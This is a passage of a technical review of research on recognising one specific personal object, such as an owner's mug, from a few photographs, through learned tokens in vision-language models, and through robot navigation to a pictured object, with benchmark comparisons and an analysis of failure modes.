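*V*ᵢ is the block from photograph *i*, *R*ᵢ is the camera's rotation relative to the first photograph, *f* is a learned filter and *M* is the number of photographs. Averaging is safer here than in the mug example because the program has already lined up the views, so it combines front with front and handle with handle. To judge a candidate, the network builds a block from it in the same way, estimates how far the object has turned relative to the template, rotates the block to match and compares it with the template.

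The network was trained on about 9,900 computer models of objects, first to reconstruct withheld views, which taught it to represent shape, and then to detect objects. On RoboTools, a new test with 20 objects in 24 cluttered real scenes, VoxDet scored 18.7, compared with 14.4 for a 2D image matcher trained on the same models. VoxDet's score fell to 15.6 without the rotation step and to 14.2 without the reconstruction training.

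The template was most useful when there were few reference images. When Li and colleagues cut the number of references from ten to two on another set of household objects, a flat-image method that compared embeddings lost up to 87 per cent of its score, while VoxDet lost less than half that percentage. However, VoxDet requires the camera's rotations and the object's location in each reference image, and it assumes that the scene contains exactly one copy of the object.

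### What NIDS-Net improved

A year later, NIDS-Net went back to flat pictures and scored 64.9 on RoboTools, more than three times VoxDet's score. This doesn't show that three-dimensional templates are a bad idea, because the methods differed in other ways. NIDS-Net used 25 references per object, while VoxDet used ten. NIDS-Net also relied on large networks trained partly on huge collections of real photographs, while VoxDet had to apply what it learned from computer models to real scenes. On two other test sets, VoxDet was much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per image compared with 3.7 for NIDS-Net.

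On the 100-object dataset, Lu and colleagues started with SAM and DINOv2, which scored 41.6, and changed one step at a time. The largest gain, to 54.9, came from better candidates. SAM on its own often proposes parts of objects or bits of background, so they first used a detector called Grounding DINO, with the prompt "objects", to draw boxes around whole objects. SAM then outlined what was in each box. Replacing DINOv2's summary embedding with the average of the patch embeddings inside the outline raised the score further, to 59.3.

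The last step, to 63.9, came from a small network called the weight adapter. It multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight between 0.5 and 1, so numbers that help tell the stored objects apart count for more in the cosine similarity. The researchers trained it on the reference images alone to bring views of the same object together and push different objects apart.

NIDS-Net limits the weights to this range because an older adapter, which adds newly computed numbers to the embedding, reached only 61.3 and sometimes labelled other objects in the scene as targets. That adapter was trained to separate the stored objects from one another, but its training did not include the objects that would surround them. Similarly, the owner's photographs of "my mug" show what the mug looks like, but they include no examples of the neighbour's mug, which the agent must reject. Even with the weight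 adapter, NIDS-Net confused objects that looked very alike and sometimes missed objects largely hidden behind others.

### Starting from one photograph

Few owners will photograph a mug from 24 directions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalize Segment Anything Model with One Shot*, start from a single picture and an outline of the object in it, which can be a rough sketch. Their method, PerSAM, runs SAM's own encoder on the reference and on the new image. It then calculates, for every location *p* in the new image, how well that location matches the object:

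*S*(*p*) = (1 / *n*) × Σᵢ cos(*r*ᵢ, *x*ₚ)

The *r*ᵢ are the features at the *n* locations inside the outline, and *x*ₚ is the feature at location *p*. PerSAM, which requires no training, gives SAM the highest-scoring location as a point on the object and the lowest-scoring one as a point on the background. SAM then outlines the region around the first point. PerSAM also uses the scores to steer SAM's attention toward likely areas, supplies the object's average feature as an extra input, and passes the outline through SAM again to refine it.

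The sum weights every part of the object equally. If a mug's only distinguishing mark covers a twentieth of its surface, the mark supplies a twentieth of the terms. Some location always has the highest score, so these steps produce an outline even when the object is absent.

PerSAM can also outline the wrong amount of an object, such as only a teddy bear's hat when the owner wants the whole bear. A variant, PerSAM-F, corrects this by learning two numbers that control how it blends SAM's outlines at three scales. Training takes about ten seconds on a fast graphics processor.

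*FoundYou* (Trivigno et al., August 2026) approaches the same task through video. SAM 2, the successor to SAM, follows an object by comparing each frame with a memory of earlier ones. FoundYou puts the reference image into this memory as an earlier frame, then treats an unrelated photograph as the next frame. SAM 2 partly relies on position and context, because objects in a video move little between frames and their surroundings stay much the same. FoundYou adds small trainable layers to reduce this reliance and leaves SAM 2 itself unchanged.

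For each reference, these layers trained on four images of the right object and eight of other objects. These eight were the ones DINOv2 rated most similar to the reference, so the network had to tell similar objects apart, such as two coffee mugs. FoundYou also returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the object is in the picture, which a robot could use for verification.

PerSAM outlined objects much more accurately on one test, PerSeg, than on another, PerMIS. On PerSeg, a set of 40 personal objects, its outlines overlapped the true ones by 89.3 per cent, PerSAM-F's by 95.3 and FoundYou's by 96.4. But most PerSeg images have only one prominent object, so an agent can succeed by finding anything of the right category. SANSA, which does exactly this, scored 95.5. On PerMIS, where scenes often contain several objects of the same category, SANSA scored only 38.2, PerSAM 42.1,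 PerSAM-F 47.8 and FoundYou 62.6.

SAM 2 already scored 60.2 on PerMIS without the added layers. The images in PerMIS come from videos, so the reference and the new image may share surroundings that SAM 2 can use. The layers made far more difference on ILIAS, where a system has to find particular objects among 100 million other images. They raised the score for ranking the right images first from 3.5 to 32.5. RoMa v2, a keypoint-style matcher from 2025 that compares pictures densely, scored 26.6. These results can't be compared with NIDS-Net's 63.9, which comes from different images and a different measure.

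Trivigno and colleagues also replaced SAM 2's encoder with others and retrained the added parts. On ILIAS, the system scored 26.6 with DINOv2, 18.5 with DINOv3 and 15.2 with SigLIP 2. DINOv3 had beaten DINOv2 at finding artworks and Wrocław's dwarves, so an encoder's rank depends on the system around it. This system was built for SAM 2, which may have put the other encoders at a disadvantage, but the result suggests that learning to follow objects through video preserves details that help to identify them.

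FoundYou still fails on close lookalikes. In the researchers' examples, it gives its highest score to an object with a similar shape, colour or texture and ranks the right one second or third. Someone searching a photo album would hardly mind, but a robot that acts on the top match would fetch the wrong object.

### Choosing among individuals of one category

*Object-Conditioned Bag of Instances for Few-Shot Personalized Instance Recognition* (Michieli, Moon and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for small devices that compares an object only with stored objects of the same category. A standard detector, YOLOv8, first draws a box around the object and names its category, such as "mug". The system then chooses the nearest match from the stored mugs, which form that category's "bag". Adding another mug means storing another entry, with no retraining.

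Because the detector learned to recognise categories, its features tend to lose the differences between objects in the same category. To recover some of them, Michieli and colleagues record the average of the features inside the box, how widely those features vary, and further statistics of their distribution. For example, a striped mug and a plain one can have the same average feature, but the striped mug's features vary more.

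The test covered nine categories of object filmed against 11 backgrounds. With one stored image from each background and two objects per category, the system chose the right object 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With five objects per category, it was right 53.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the choice was not restricted to one category, accuracy in the two-object test fell to 70.9 per cent.

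The researchers computed these figures only from images in which the detector had named the category correctly. If it called a mug a bowl, the system would search the wrong bag. The restriction does not remove distractors of the same category from the bag, and these matter most when someone asks for "my mug".

### What more photographs add and what they miss

FoundYou measures most clearly what each extra photograph adds. The researchers gave the method one to four reference photographs per object on ILIAS and used it to reorder the 1,000 images that a simpler search had ranked highest. It can use all the references at once, so one part of a new image can match the front view while another matches the side. The other methods compare two images at a time, and the researchers averaged their scores over the references.

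| Method | 1 reference | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundYou | 30.1 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 34.2 |
| AMES, a learned method for reordering results | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| RoMa v2 | 27.5 | 28.2 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
| MASt3R, a matcher that uses 3D geometry | 24.3 | 26.0 | 27.2 | 27.5 |

The original order scored 22.9, and a perfect reordering would have scored only 38.9 because the simpler search had already missed some of the right images. FoundYou achieved 45 per cent of the possible improvement with one reference and 71 per cent with four. Adding a fourth photograph made RoMa v2's results worse, possibly because of averaging. A reference that shows another side of the object lowers the mean even when the object is the right one. The researchers do not compare these methods under the maximum rule, so the table may overstate FoundYou's advantage with several references.

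Taking more photographs from the same angles won't show an object's unseen sides. The 24 views in the 100-object dataset were all taken from 45 degrees above, so none shows the underside of a mug, which could be visible when the mug is lying on its side in a sink. A three-dimensional template can help with shape, since VoxDet can roughly reconstruct views it never received. But it can't reveal a sticker on the base that no photograph shows.

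Lighting poses a similar problem. Photographs taken in one session at one table share the same light, and more of them would not show how the mug looks under a yellow kitchen lamp. None of these experiments varied only the light, so they do not show how much a change in lighting reduces accuracy. An owner with time for only five photographs should probably take them in different rooms as well as from different sides.

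Michieli and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of new surroundings. When they stored a single image from one background and tested on all 11, accuracy with two individuals per category fell from 77.1 to 64.4 per cent. The drop comes from both the unfamiliar backgrounds and having one stored image instead of 11.

Their tests of the background mask, which discards everything outside the detector's box, isolate the second cause better. Removing the mask lowered performance by 2.6 percentage points when the stored images covered every background, and by 5.1 points when they covered only one. Without the mask, the system had stored some of the background as part of the object. When Shen and colleagues stopped blanking out the background around each candidate, average precision similarly fell from 39.1 to 36.0.

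## Can a vision-language model learn a name for one object from a few images?

Photographs can show an agent which mug is its owner's, but people usually ask for things in sentences. A request such as "bring the mug I left by the kettle" refers to one particular mug using words that any vision-language model can already process. To use the whole request, the model needs a word for that mug, which researchers can teach it as a learned token from a few photographs. It is hard to make the token refer to that mug rather than to mugs in general.

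### Adding a word to a frozen model

A text encoder starts by looking up the embedding of each word, or piece of a word, in a table. To create a learned token, a program adds a row to this table and adjusts only that row. Because the rest of the network doesn't change, sentences without the new word produce the same output as before.

In *This is my unicorn, Fluffy*, Cohen, Gal and colleagues (2022) taught names for specific objects to CLIP, whose image and text embeddings can be compared directly. Their method, PALAVRA (Portuguese for "word"), requires the owner to supply a few photographs of the object and state its type, such as "mug" or "short sleeve top". The owner doesn't have to photograph other mugs, because people find good counterexamples harder to collect than pictures of their own things.

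A small network first guesses an embedding for the new word from the whole set of photographs. The team trained this network once, on captioned pictures of common things, and every user can share it. The program then puts the word into a sentence such as "A photo of a [my mug]" and runs the sentence through CLIP's text encoder. If the word is good, the sentence's embedding lands close to the average embedding of the photographs. This is called cycle consistency, because the path leads from the photographs to a word and back to where it began. The program adjusts the word to reduce this loss:

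loss = −log [ exp(cos(*p*, *s*)) / (exp(cos(*p*, *s*)) + 2 exp(cos(*t*, *s*))) ]

Here *p* is the average embedding of the photographs, *s* is the embedding of the sentence, and *t* is the embedding of the stated type. The loss falls as *s* moves toward *p* and away from *t*.

Suppose the new word means only "mug". The sentence might then have a similarity of 1 with the type and 0.6 with the photographs, which gives a loss of 1.38. A word that also captures the blue print on the owner's mug might have similarities of 0.6 with the type and 0.7 with the photographs. This gives a lower loss of 1.03, so training favors the second word.

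Stating that the object is a mug partly makes up for the lack of photographs of other mugs. It pushes the new name away from the general meaning of "mug", but it doesn't show which details set this mug apart. If every photograph shows the same kitchen counter, the name can move away from "mug" by including the counter in its meaning.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the new words worked in ordinary sentences by using them to search for photographs of 50 particular items of clothing. A typical query was "White cabinets are behind the [my skirt]". The search had to find the photograph of that skirt in that setting among photographs of the same skirt elsewhere and of other clothes in similar places. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the right photograph and averaged the scores, so 100 per cent means the right photograph always came first.

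PALAVRA scored 28.4 per cent with the full sentence and 19.4 with the new word alone. A full sentence with "skirt" in place of the new word scored 17.6. The new word and the description therefore both helped, although the search was still far from reliable. An alternative that adds a trained layer after the text encoder scored 13.4 with the name alone but only 5.9 with full sentences. That layer was trained on one fixed phrase and worked poorly with any other wording, which is a good reason to add the word at the input.

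More description did not always help. When the task was to outline the object in a picture, PALAVRA did better with the name alone. Cohen and colleagues suspect that naming the surroundings draws CLIP's attention to them, so a request for "the mug by the kettle" could lead the system to outline the kettle.

### Building a name from features of the category

Yeh, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Personalizing Vision-Language Models to Find Named Instances in Video*, tried to keep the background out of the token by building it from features that objects of the same category share:

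*w* = *Cz*

The matrix *C* holds 512 features for a category, such as dogs or guitars, and *z* holds the weight of each feature for one individual. Their product *w* is the embedding of the new word. For cars, the features might correspond to colour, brand or age, but training doesn't ensure that each one has a meaning a person could name.

To learn these features, the team searched the transcripts of 50,000 online videos for phrases such as "this is my". They then used CLIP to check whether the picture matched the words that followed, which left 2,908 named things. Training on these taught the system which features help tell individuals apart. In this "meta" step, the system practises learning names before it is given images of the user's own belongings. It then keeps the shared features, discards the weights for the practice objects, and fits new weights for each of the user's things.

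The program also needs examples of what a name does not refer to. Yeh and colleagues used the other objects in each training batch, along with shots from the same video in which the named object probably does not appear. If some shots show a guitar and others show an empty chair in the same room, a token that encodes only the room would match both. Without the shots from the same video, average precision on a test with 15 named things fell from 56.4 to 47.4 per cent, a larger drop than from any other change the team tried.

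Training also pulls each name's token toward its category, whereas PALAVRA pushes it away. Staying close to "guitar" keeps the token from describing the room. Contrast with other named things keeps it from meaning any guitar, but this contrast is weak if few of those things are guitars. CLIP also confused guitars during the automatic search for training examples, collecting shots of other guitars as further examples of one person's guitar.

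On PALAVRA's clothing test, the method scored 34.4 per cent with the same version of CLIP and 38.4 per cent with a version that divides images into smaller patches. Both studies measure search through a collection that always contains the right answer, but an assistant also has to answer when someone asks whether the mug is there.

### From search to conversation

In 2024, two systems let models that answer in text use names for specific objects. In *MyVLM*, Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that the image features inside such models did not separate an object well enough from similar ones. They therefore used a separate classifier for each object to detect, from CLIP embeddings, whether it is in the picture. If it is, the system adds a learned embedding to the image features, and the model uses the object's name in its caption.

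The team trained that embedding on three to five photographs with captions containing the name. The model uses the embedding to describe the object, but the classifier alone identifies it. If the classifier mistakes something else for the object, the model describes that thing using the object's name. In an example in *Personalization Toolkit* (2025), MyVLM captioned a doll as the owner's cat statue.

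*Yo'LLaVA* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed the separate classifier. From five photographs, the system learns a name and 16 further tokens that together replace a written description, as if the prompt said "my mug is" followed by 16 invented words. The model stays frozen except for the output weights that let it write the new name.

Yo'LLaVA learns mainly from questions such as "Can you see my mug in this photo?". It also trains on questions about the object's colour and shape without showing the photograph, because otherwise the model could read these details from the photograph and the object's learned tokens would not need to store them.

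### Why the training needs other mugs

If the program trains only on the five photographs of the owner's mug, the right answer to every recognition question is "yes", and the tokens can fit the data perfectly by making the model always say yes. Adding 100 random pictures from the web rules this out. But if none of those pictures contains a mug, the tokens can still fit the data by standing for mugs in general. Only pictures of other mugs, called hard negatives, rule that out.

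The table counts the mistakes that three possible meanings would make in this invented case.

| What the tokens mean | 5 photographs of the owner's mug | 100 random pictures | 100 pictures of other mugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Any mug | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A mug with this blue print | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the last column, the second and third meanings fit equally well, and training doesn't favor the more specific one. The model may even learn "any mug" first, because it already represents that idea.

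Nguyen and colleagues used about 100 random pictures and about 100 hard negatives per subject, which they chose for their CLIP similarity to the owner's photographs. They scored recognition as the average of the accuracy on pictures with the subject and the accuracy on pictures without it. With recognition questions but no hard negatives, the score was 70.7 per cent. Adding questions about colour and shape raised it to 75.4, and adding hard negatives raised it to 91.4.

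That gain is large considering that the test contained few close lookalikes. The test covered 40 people, pets, landmarks, objects and characters, and the pictures without a given subject were the test pictures of the other 39. Some of these showed the same kind of subject, since ten of the 40 were people, but nobody had chosen them to resemble the target. *Gate-and-Merge* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which each of 118 subjects has ten lookalike pictures in the test and others in training.

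CLIP similarity is an imperfect way to choose hard negatives. A picture may resemble the owner's photograph because of the table rather than the mug. If the mug is mass-produced, the search may also return an identical one, and the model is then trained to answer "no" to something that looks exactly like the target. The tokens can then distinguish the two only by encoding something incidental, such as the owner's kitchen.

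Backgrounds can badly mislead an encoder. In an example from *NearID* (2026), a program painted a different seashell into the background of the original photograph. SigLIP 2 gave this image a similarity of 0.97 to the original, but gave a picture of the original shell in another setting only 0.79. A hard negative made this way is more informative than a photograph of another mug in another kitchen, because only the object differs. An owner could make similar negatives by photographing the household's other mugs in the same spot.

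### Leaving the photographs in the prompt

Many newer systems give the model the reference images along with the question instead of training it on each object. The model learns "in context", meaning that it uses information in its input and its weights do not change. The owner can correct a mistake by replacing a photograph.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-4V, a leading commercial model at the time. With five reference images in the prompt, GPT-4V scored 92.5 per cent on recognition, against 92.4 for Yo'LLaVA's learned tokens. LLaVA, the model on which Yo'LLaVA is built, did worse with words alone, scoring 82.2 per cent with a short description written by a person. With a description of about 1,300 tokens assembled from captions, its score fell to 65.0, perhaps because the captions were full of irrelevant detail about the surroundings.

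In that comparison, the main advantage of learned tokens was that fewer were needed. Each image took up about 1,000 tokens of GPT-4V's input, whereas Yo'LLaVA used 16. *Personalized Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) combines the two ideas by using a trained encoder to turn a reference image into 16 tokens, so a new object needs no training of its own.

When a user has many objects, a program can keep photographs of them in a database and retrieve only the relevant ones. *Training-Free Personalization via Retrieval and Reasoning on Fingerprints* (2025) describes R2P, a system that stores one reference image, a name and a category for each object. It finds likely matches and then has the vision-language model reason about which one is present. If the encoder that selects those matches misses the right object, the model never receives its photograph.

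A model can also answer from general expectations even when it has been given the personal information. If the profile describes a white mug, the model may answer "yes" when asked whether the owner's mug is in a picture of a desk with some white mug on it. *Training-Free VLM Personalization via Calibrated Residual Decoding* (2026) tries to separate the two influences. It compares the model's predictions when given the owner's profile, an altered profile and an empty one, and gives extra weight to what the real profile changes. This requires several computations for each answer.

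### Matching one photograph among five

*IIR-VLM* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models identify an individual from photographs in the prompt. Each question shows a query image and five other images, and the model must choose the one that shows the same individual as the query. The benchmark has 500 questions each for people, faces, pets and household objects. Every wrong image has a similarity to the query above 0.5, as measured by a general encoder, so most are plausible alternatives.

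The gallery always contains the right answer, so the benchmark tests identification and not verification. A random guess is correct 20 per cent of the time.

IIR-VLM adds an expert encoder to a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For household objects, the expert is a copy of DINOv2 that the team retrained to bring photographs of the same product together and push different products apart. The expert produces one embedding *e* for the whole image. The program compares it with the model's own feature *f*ᵢ for each region of the image and adds it in proportion to the match:

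new feature *i* = *f*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ*e*

The weight *A*ᵢ is larger where the region matches the expert's embedding more closely, so the language model receives its usual description of the scene plus extra identity information, concentrated where the object probably is. The team trained only the parts that connect the encoders to the language model, first on gallery questions and then on captions that refer to the matching individual.

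| System | Objects, % correct | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, unchanged | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unchanged | 70.8 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unchanged | 89.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on gallery questions | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| The same, with expert encoders | 92.9 | 91.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, got 89.8 per cent of the object questions right without special training. The small model matched it only after training on photographs of other products from the same collection. Most of the small model's improvement came from that training, and the expert added 3.3 points on objects. The expert helped more when the wrong images looked more like the query.

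Comparing embeddings from the expert alone, with no language model, gave 91.4 per cent on objects, while the original DINOv2 gave 58.5. The full system scored 91.2 after it had also learned to write captions. If a robot only has to pick the matching picture, the expert is enough. The language model is useful when the request also requires understanding the scene.

### Lookalikes in a crowded picture

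Gallery questions show each candidate in its own image, which makes the choice easier than in an ordinary room. Kim, Lhim and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, used cluttered pictures in which the target often appears beside something similar. Their benchmark, MPRBench, has 1,667 four-option questions covering 69 people and 50 objects. A model receives reference images and a written profile, then answers questions such as what a person in the picture will probably do next. One of the wrong options usually describes the lookalike, so the researchers can tell when a model has mistaken it for the target.

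The first column below covers questions that need only visual information. The other two columns cover a smaller set of questions about what will happen next, before and after the researchers edited the lookalikes out of the pictures. MC-LLaVA learns tokens for several subjects together, and RAP is a retrieval system whose language model had extra training on personal questions.

| System | Source of identity | Visual questions, % | Lookalikes present, % | Lookalikes removed, % |
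|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yo'LLaVA | learned tokens | 39.0 | 52.4 | 66.3 |
| MC-LLaVA | learned tokens | 48.4 | 60.2 | 75.8 |
| RAP | retrieval | 40.1 | 57.3 | 65.3 |
| R2P | retrieval | 54.8 | 63.1 | 85.3 |
| LLaVA | images in the prompt | 60.2 | 68.9 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images in the prompt | 77.9 | 83.5 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5 | images in the prompt | 80.3 | 88.4 | 95.8 |

Every system improved when the lookalikes were edited out of the pictures. Part of the gain may come from the multiple-choice format, since a wrong option that described the lookalike no longer fits anything in the picture and is easier to rule out. But picking the wrong individual was also the most common error across the benchmark, and more reasoning did little to correct it. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length before answering scored 23.1 points higher than the standard version on questions that combine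 images and text, but only 2.2 points higher on visual ones.

Yo'LLaVA's score of 39.0 isn't directly comparable to the 92.4 it achieved on its own test, because these questions have four options and require reasoning as well as recognition. A fairer comparison is with LLaVA, the model Yo'LLaVA is built on. LLaVA scored 21 points higher when given the reference images in its prompt.

Kim and colleagues suspect that a few tokens can't hold enough visual detail. On questions about how an object's appearance has changed since the reference photograph, LLaVA with the photograph answered 90.2 per cent correctly, compared with 65.0 for MC-LLaVA and 42.3 for Yo'LLaVA. A token trained to answer "is this my mug?" need not record details that don't help with that question, but the owner may later ask about them.

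A misleading profile can also cause wrong answers from a model that sees the picture clearly. Most models became less accurate when the researchers added false leads to the text, such as an invented past event that shared keywords with a wrong answer but did not fit the scene. Misleading pictures had no consistent effect on questions answerable from the text alone.

The third kind of distraction was the user's other belongings and acquaintances. For models that take images in the prompt, the researchers added the profiles and photographs of the four subjects that looked most like the target. GPT-5's overall score on the benchmark fell from 83.1 to 79.9 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.1 to 78.5 and GPT-4o's from 69.4 to 60.5. All the material fit in these models' prompts, so the difficulty was using the right part of it. R2P, which chose from an enlarged database, lost 2.9 points.

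### Costs, forgetting and large collections

A learned token takes the most work to set up. For each new object, Yo'LLaVA needs five photographs, a search for about 100 lookalikes and up to 15 passes through the training data. MyVLM also needs captions. When images go in the prompt, the owner adds an object by photographing it. IIR-VLM also needs a lot of training, but only once, and that training works for every later object in the categories it covers.

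Freezing the model protects well against forgetting, because the old words and weights don't change, but answers can still be poor when the new token is in use. *Personalization Toolkit* reports that MyVLM's captions were shorter than the original model's, contained invented details and were sometimes incomprehensible. RAP, which retrains the language model, had the lowest overall score on MPRBench, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the retraining weakened its reasoning.

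Learned tokens save space when a user has many objects. Fifty objects learned the way Yo'LLaVA does it need 850 tokens, including the names, while one photograph of each needs about 50,000 at GPT-4V's rate. But Yo'LLaVA trains each name separately, using pictures from the web as negative examples. If the owner has three similar mugs, nothing in that process trains the model not to use the first mug's name for the other two. A designer could use each mug's photographs as hard negatives for the others, but would then have to retrain the old names whenever a new mug arrives. A database avoids the retraining, although searching it also gets harder with every similar mug.

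None of these studies changes only the viewpoint, so the evidence on unseen sides is indirect. PALAVRA fits its word to the average of the photographs, which can blur the front and back of a mug together, as averaging similarity scores over many views also can. Storing the photographs instead keeps the views separate. Yo'LLaVA's accuracy rose gradually as training photographs increased from one to ten, first passing 90 per cent at five. That suggests the tokens benefit from variety, but the gain could come from new angles, lighting or backgrounds.

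### Saying yes when the object is absent

Yo'LLaVA's test set provides the most direct comparison of how systems handle an absent target. Shi and colleagues also used it to test a version of IIR-VLM that can reject a match. The table shows how often each system recognised the target when it was present and how often it reported the target when it was absent.

| System | Reference images | Recognised when present, % | False recognition when absent, % |
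|---|---|---|---|
| Yo'LLaVA, learned tokens | 5 | 94.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4V, images in the prompt | 1 | 80.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4V, images in the prompt | 5 | 85.1 | 0.2 |
| IIR-VLM, image in the prompt | 1 | 89.0 | 2.6 |

Yo'LLaVA recognized the subject most often but also had the most false recognitions. The false recognition rate matters for a robot that looks in many places. If the robot checks ten pictures that don't contain the mug and the errors are independent, a rate of 10.2 per cent gives it a 66 per cent chance of at least one false recognition. At 2.6 per cent, the chance is 23 per cent. Errors in successive pictures from one room are not really independent, since the same lookalike can cause the same error in all of them.

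The ranking may also depend on the test. On MyVLM's set of 29 objects, IIR-VLM falsely recognised the target in 9.5 per cent of the pictures without it, compared with 4.3 per cent for Yo'LLaVA. Most of the pictures without the target in Yo'LLaVA's set show something quite different from it, so the false recognition rates could be much higher in a kitchen full of similar mugs. A robot's controller is trained separately and would not have been trained on the new name, so the name helps it only if another part of the system first locates the named object in the image.

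## How does an agent search for one object and confirm that it has found it?

Stored photographs and learned names help an agent recognise its target once the target is in view, but a robot sent to find a mug usually starts where it can't see the mug. It has to explore, and it passes similar-looking objects on the way. It meets these candidates one at a time, often from across a room, so it can't just pick the best of them. It has to verify each one, and the search ends when it accepts a candidate, even if that candidate is the wrong object.

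### The task

In instance image navigation, an agent starts at a random point in a building it has never seen and receives a photograph of one object in that building. Krantz and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2022, used scans of real interiors and six kinds of object: chairs, couches, beds, toilets, televisions and plants. They kept only photographs that show more than 70 per cent of the object's observable surface. In the version that later studies use, the agent succeeds if it takes no more than 1,000 steps and stops within one metre of the object, at a spot from which it could see the object by turning or looking up or down.

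The first baseline was a single network that turned camera images directly into movements. After 3.5 billion training steps, it fitted the training scenes well but succeeded in only 5.5 per cent of trials in new scenes.

### Exploring and matching keypoints

Krantz, Gervet and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images*, divided the task among existing programs and trained none of them further. Their system, Mod-IIN, draws a floor map as it moves and keeps heading for the nearest frontier, a boundary between explored and unexplored space. At every step it also compares the goal photograph with the current camera image. One network finds keypoints in both images, and another, SuperGlue, pairs them up and gives each pair a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Mod-IIN accepts a match when the confidences add up to enough:

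Σᵢ *c*ᵢ ≥ 24.5

Thirty pairs with an average confidence of 0.85 would total 25.5 and pass, while thirty with an average of 0.75 would total 22.5 and fail. The researchers chose the threshold that best balanced missed matches against false ones on 2,270 photographs of 121 objects from the training scenes.

After a match, Mod-IIN still has to locate the object. It outlines the object in the goal photograph and keeps only the keypoints inside the outline, so that it doesn't drive to a matching picture on the wall behind the object. A depth camera measures the distance to those points, and a path planner guides the robot there.

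Mod-IIN succeeded in 56.1 per cent of trials, and it found its target in seven of eight further trials with a real robot in an office and an apartment. Matching keypoints worked much better than comparing whole images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. In a variant with a simpler way of locating the object, keypoint matching succeeded in 48.8 per cent of trials and the CLIP comparison in 9.7 per cent. The CLIP version used up all its steps in 92 per cent of trials.

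Krantz and colleagues examined 100 of Mod-IIN's failures. In 41, the agent saw the target but didn't recognise it. In 23, it accepted something else as the target, often because keypoints in the photograph's background matched what it saw. In 13, it explored without finding the object, and the rest were errors in locating the object or driving to it. When the simulator gave the agent the object's exact location as soon as it came into view, success rose to 84.5 per cent, so problems with recognition and localisation caused far more failures than problems with exploration.

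### Getting closer before deciding

A lower threshold would reduce the 41 missed targets but add to the 23 false matches. One way around this is to let the agent postpone its decision. *Instance-aware Exploration-Verification-Exploitation for Instance ImageGoal Navigation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called IEVE that can do this.

IEVE first works out the category of the pictured object, for example "bed". While exploring, it treats every bed it sees as a possible target and counts the keypoints that match the photograph. It then does one of three things:

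- If the count is above an upper threshold, it accepts the bed and drives to it.
- If the count is below a lower threshold and the bed is close, it rejects the bed and goes on exploring.
- Otherwise it moves toward the bed and counts again.

The upper threshold is high at a distance and falls as the agent approaches. A distant object fills few pixels and yields few matches even when it is the target, so a low count from across the room is weak evidence that it is the wrong object. In a separate test on pairs of images, a fixed threshold of 100 keypoints rejected nearly all the true targets at the greatest distances.

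With this rule, IEVE succeeded in 68.4 per cent of trials, compared with 62.0 per cent for the same system with a single fixed threshold and no approach step. In another configuration, the success rate rose from 59.0 to 66.6 per cent. Because the agent both moves closer and adjusts its threshold to the distance, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributes.

The rule also accounts for only about half of IEVE's lead over Mod-IIN, because even the version with a fixed threshold beat Mod-IIN by about six points. IEVE uses different keypoint software, has a trained exploration policy and can move at continuously varying speeds, whereas Mod-IIN moves in steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 30 degrees. When Lei and colleagues used a stronger network, InternImage, to find and outline objects, success reached 70.2 per cent.

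### Conflicting claims of the best result

Two later papers also claim leading results on this task. The system in *UniGoal* (2025) represents the goal and the explored scene as graphs of objects and their relations, then searches for a part of the scene that matches the goal. It succeeded in 60.2 per cent of trials. In *VLingNav*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report 60.8 per cent for a vision-language-action model that takes in the camera's video and the goal and outputs a path, sometimes reasoning in words first. They call this state of the art, although IEVE had reported 70.2 per cent two years earlier.

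The last column below also accounts for efficiency by giving less credit for longer routes. A success by a path twice as long as necessary counts as half.

| System | Training for the task | Keypoint matching | Success, % | Success weighted by path, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-IIN | none | yes | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| IEVE with Mask R-CNN | category classifier and exploration | yes | 68.4 | 24.1 |
| IEVE with InternImage | exploration | yes | 70.2 | 25.2 |
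| UniGoal | none | yes | 60.2 | 23.7 |
| VLingNav before practice | imitation of recorded routes | no | 51.1 | 32.6 |
| VLingNav | the same, then practice in simulation | no | 60.8 | 37.4 |

The claims conflict mainly because the teams compared their systems with different ones. *UniGoal* claims the lead only among systems with no training for the task and among "universal" systems, which accept several kinds of goal. IEVE belongs to neither group, because its designers built it for this one task and trained parts of it on the benchmark's training scenes. Wang and colleagues make the broader claim, but they don't include IEVE in their comparison.

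VLingNav uses the same network to search for a specific object, search for any object of a category, or follow a person. Its final training stage included this benchmark's training scenes and raised its success rate by 9.7 points. Without that stage, it would have ranked below Mod-IIN.

The 0.6-point gap between VLingNav and UniGoal means little, because on the benchmark's 1,000 validation trials chance alone can move a score near 60 per cent by about three points either way. IEVE's lead of more than nine points is too large for chance to explain. On these figures, IEVE finds the right object most often, UniGoal does best among the methods not trained for the task, and VLingNav takes by far the shortest routes. VLingNav also achieves its result without a separate keypoint matcher to confirm the target.

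### Small belongings among lookalikes

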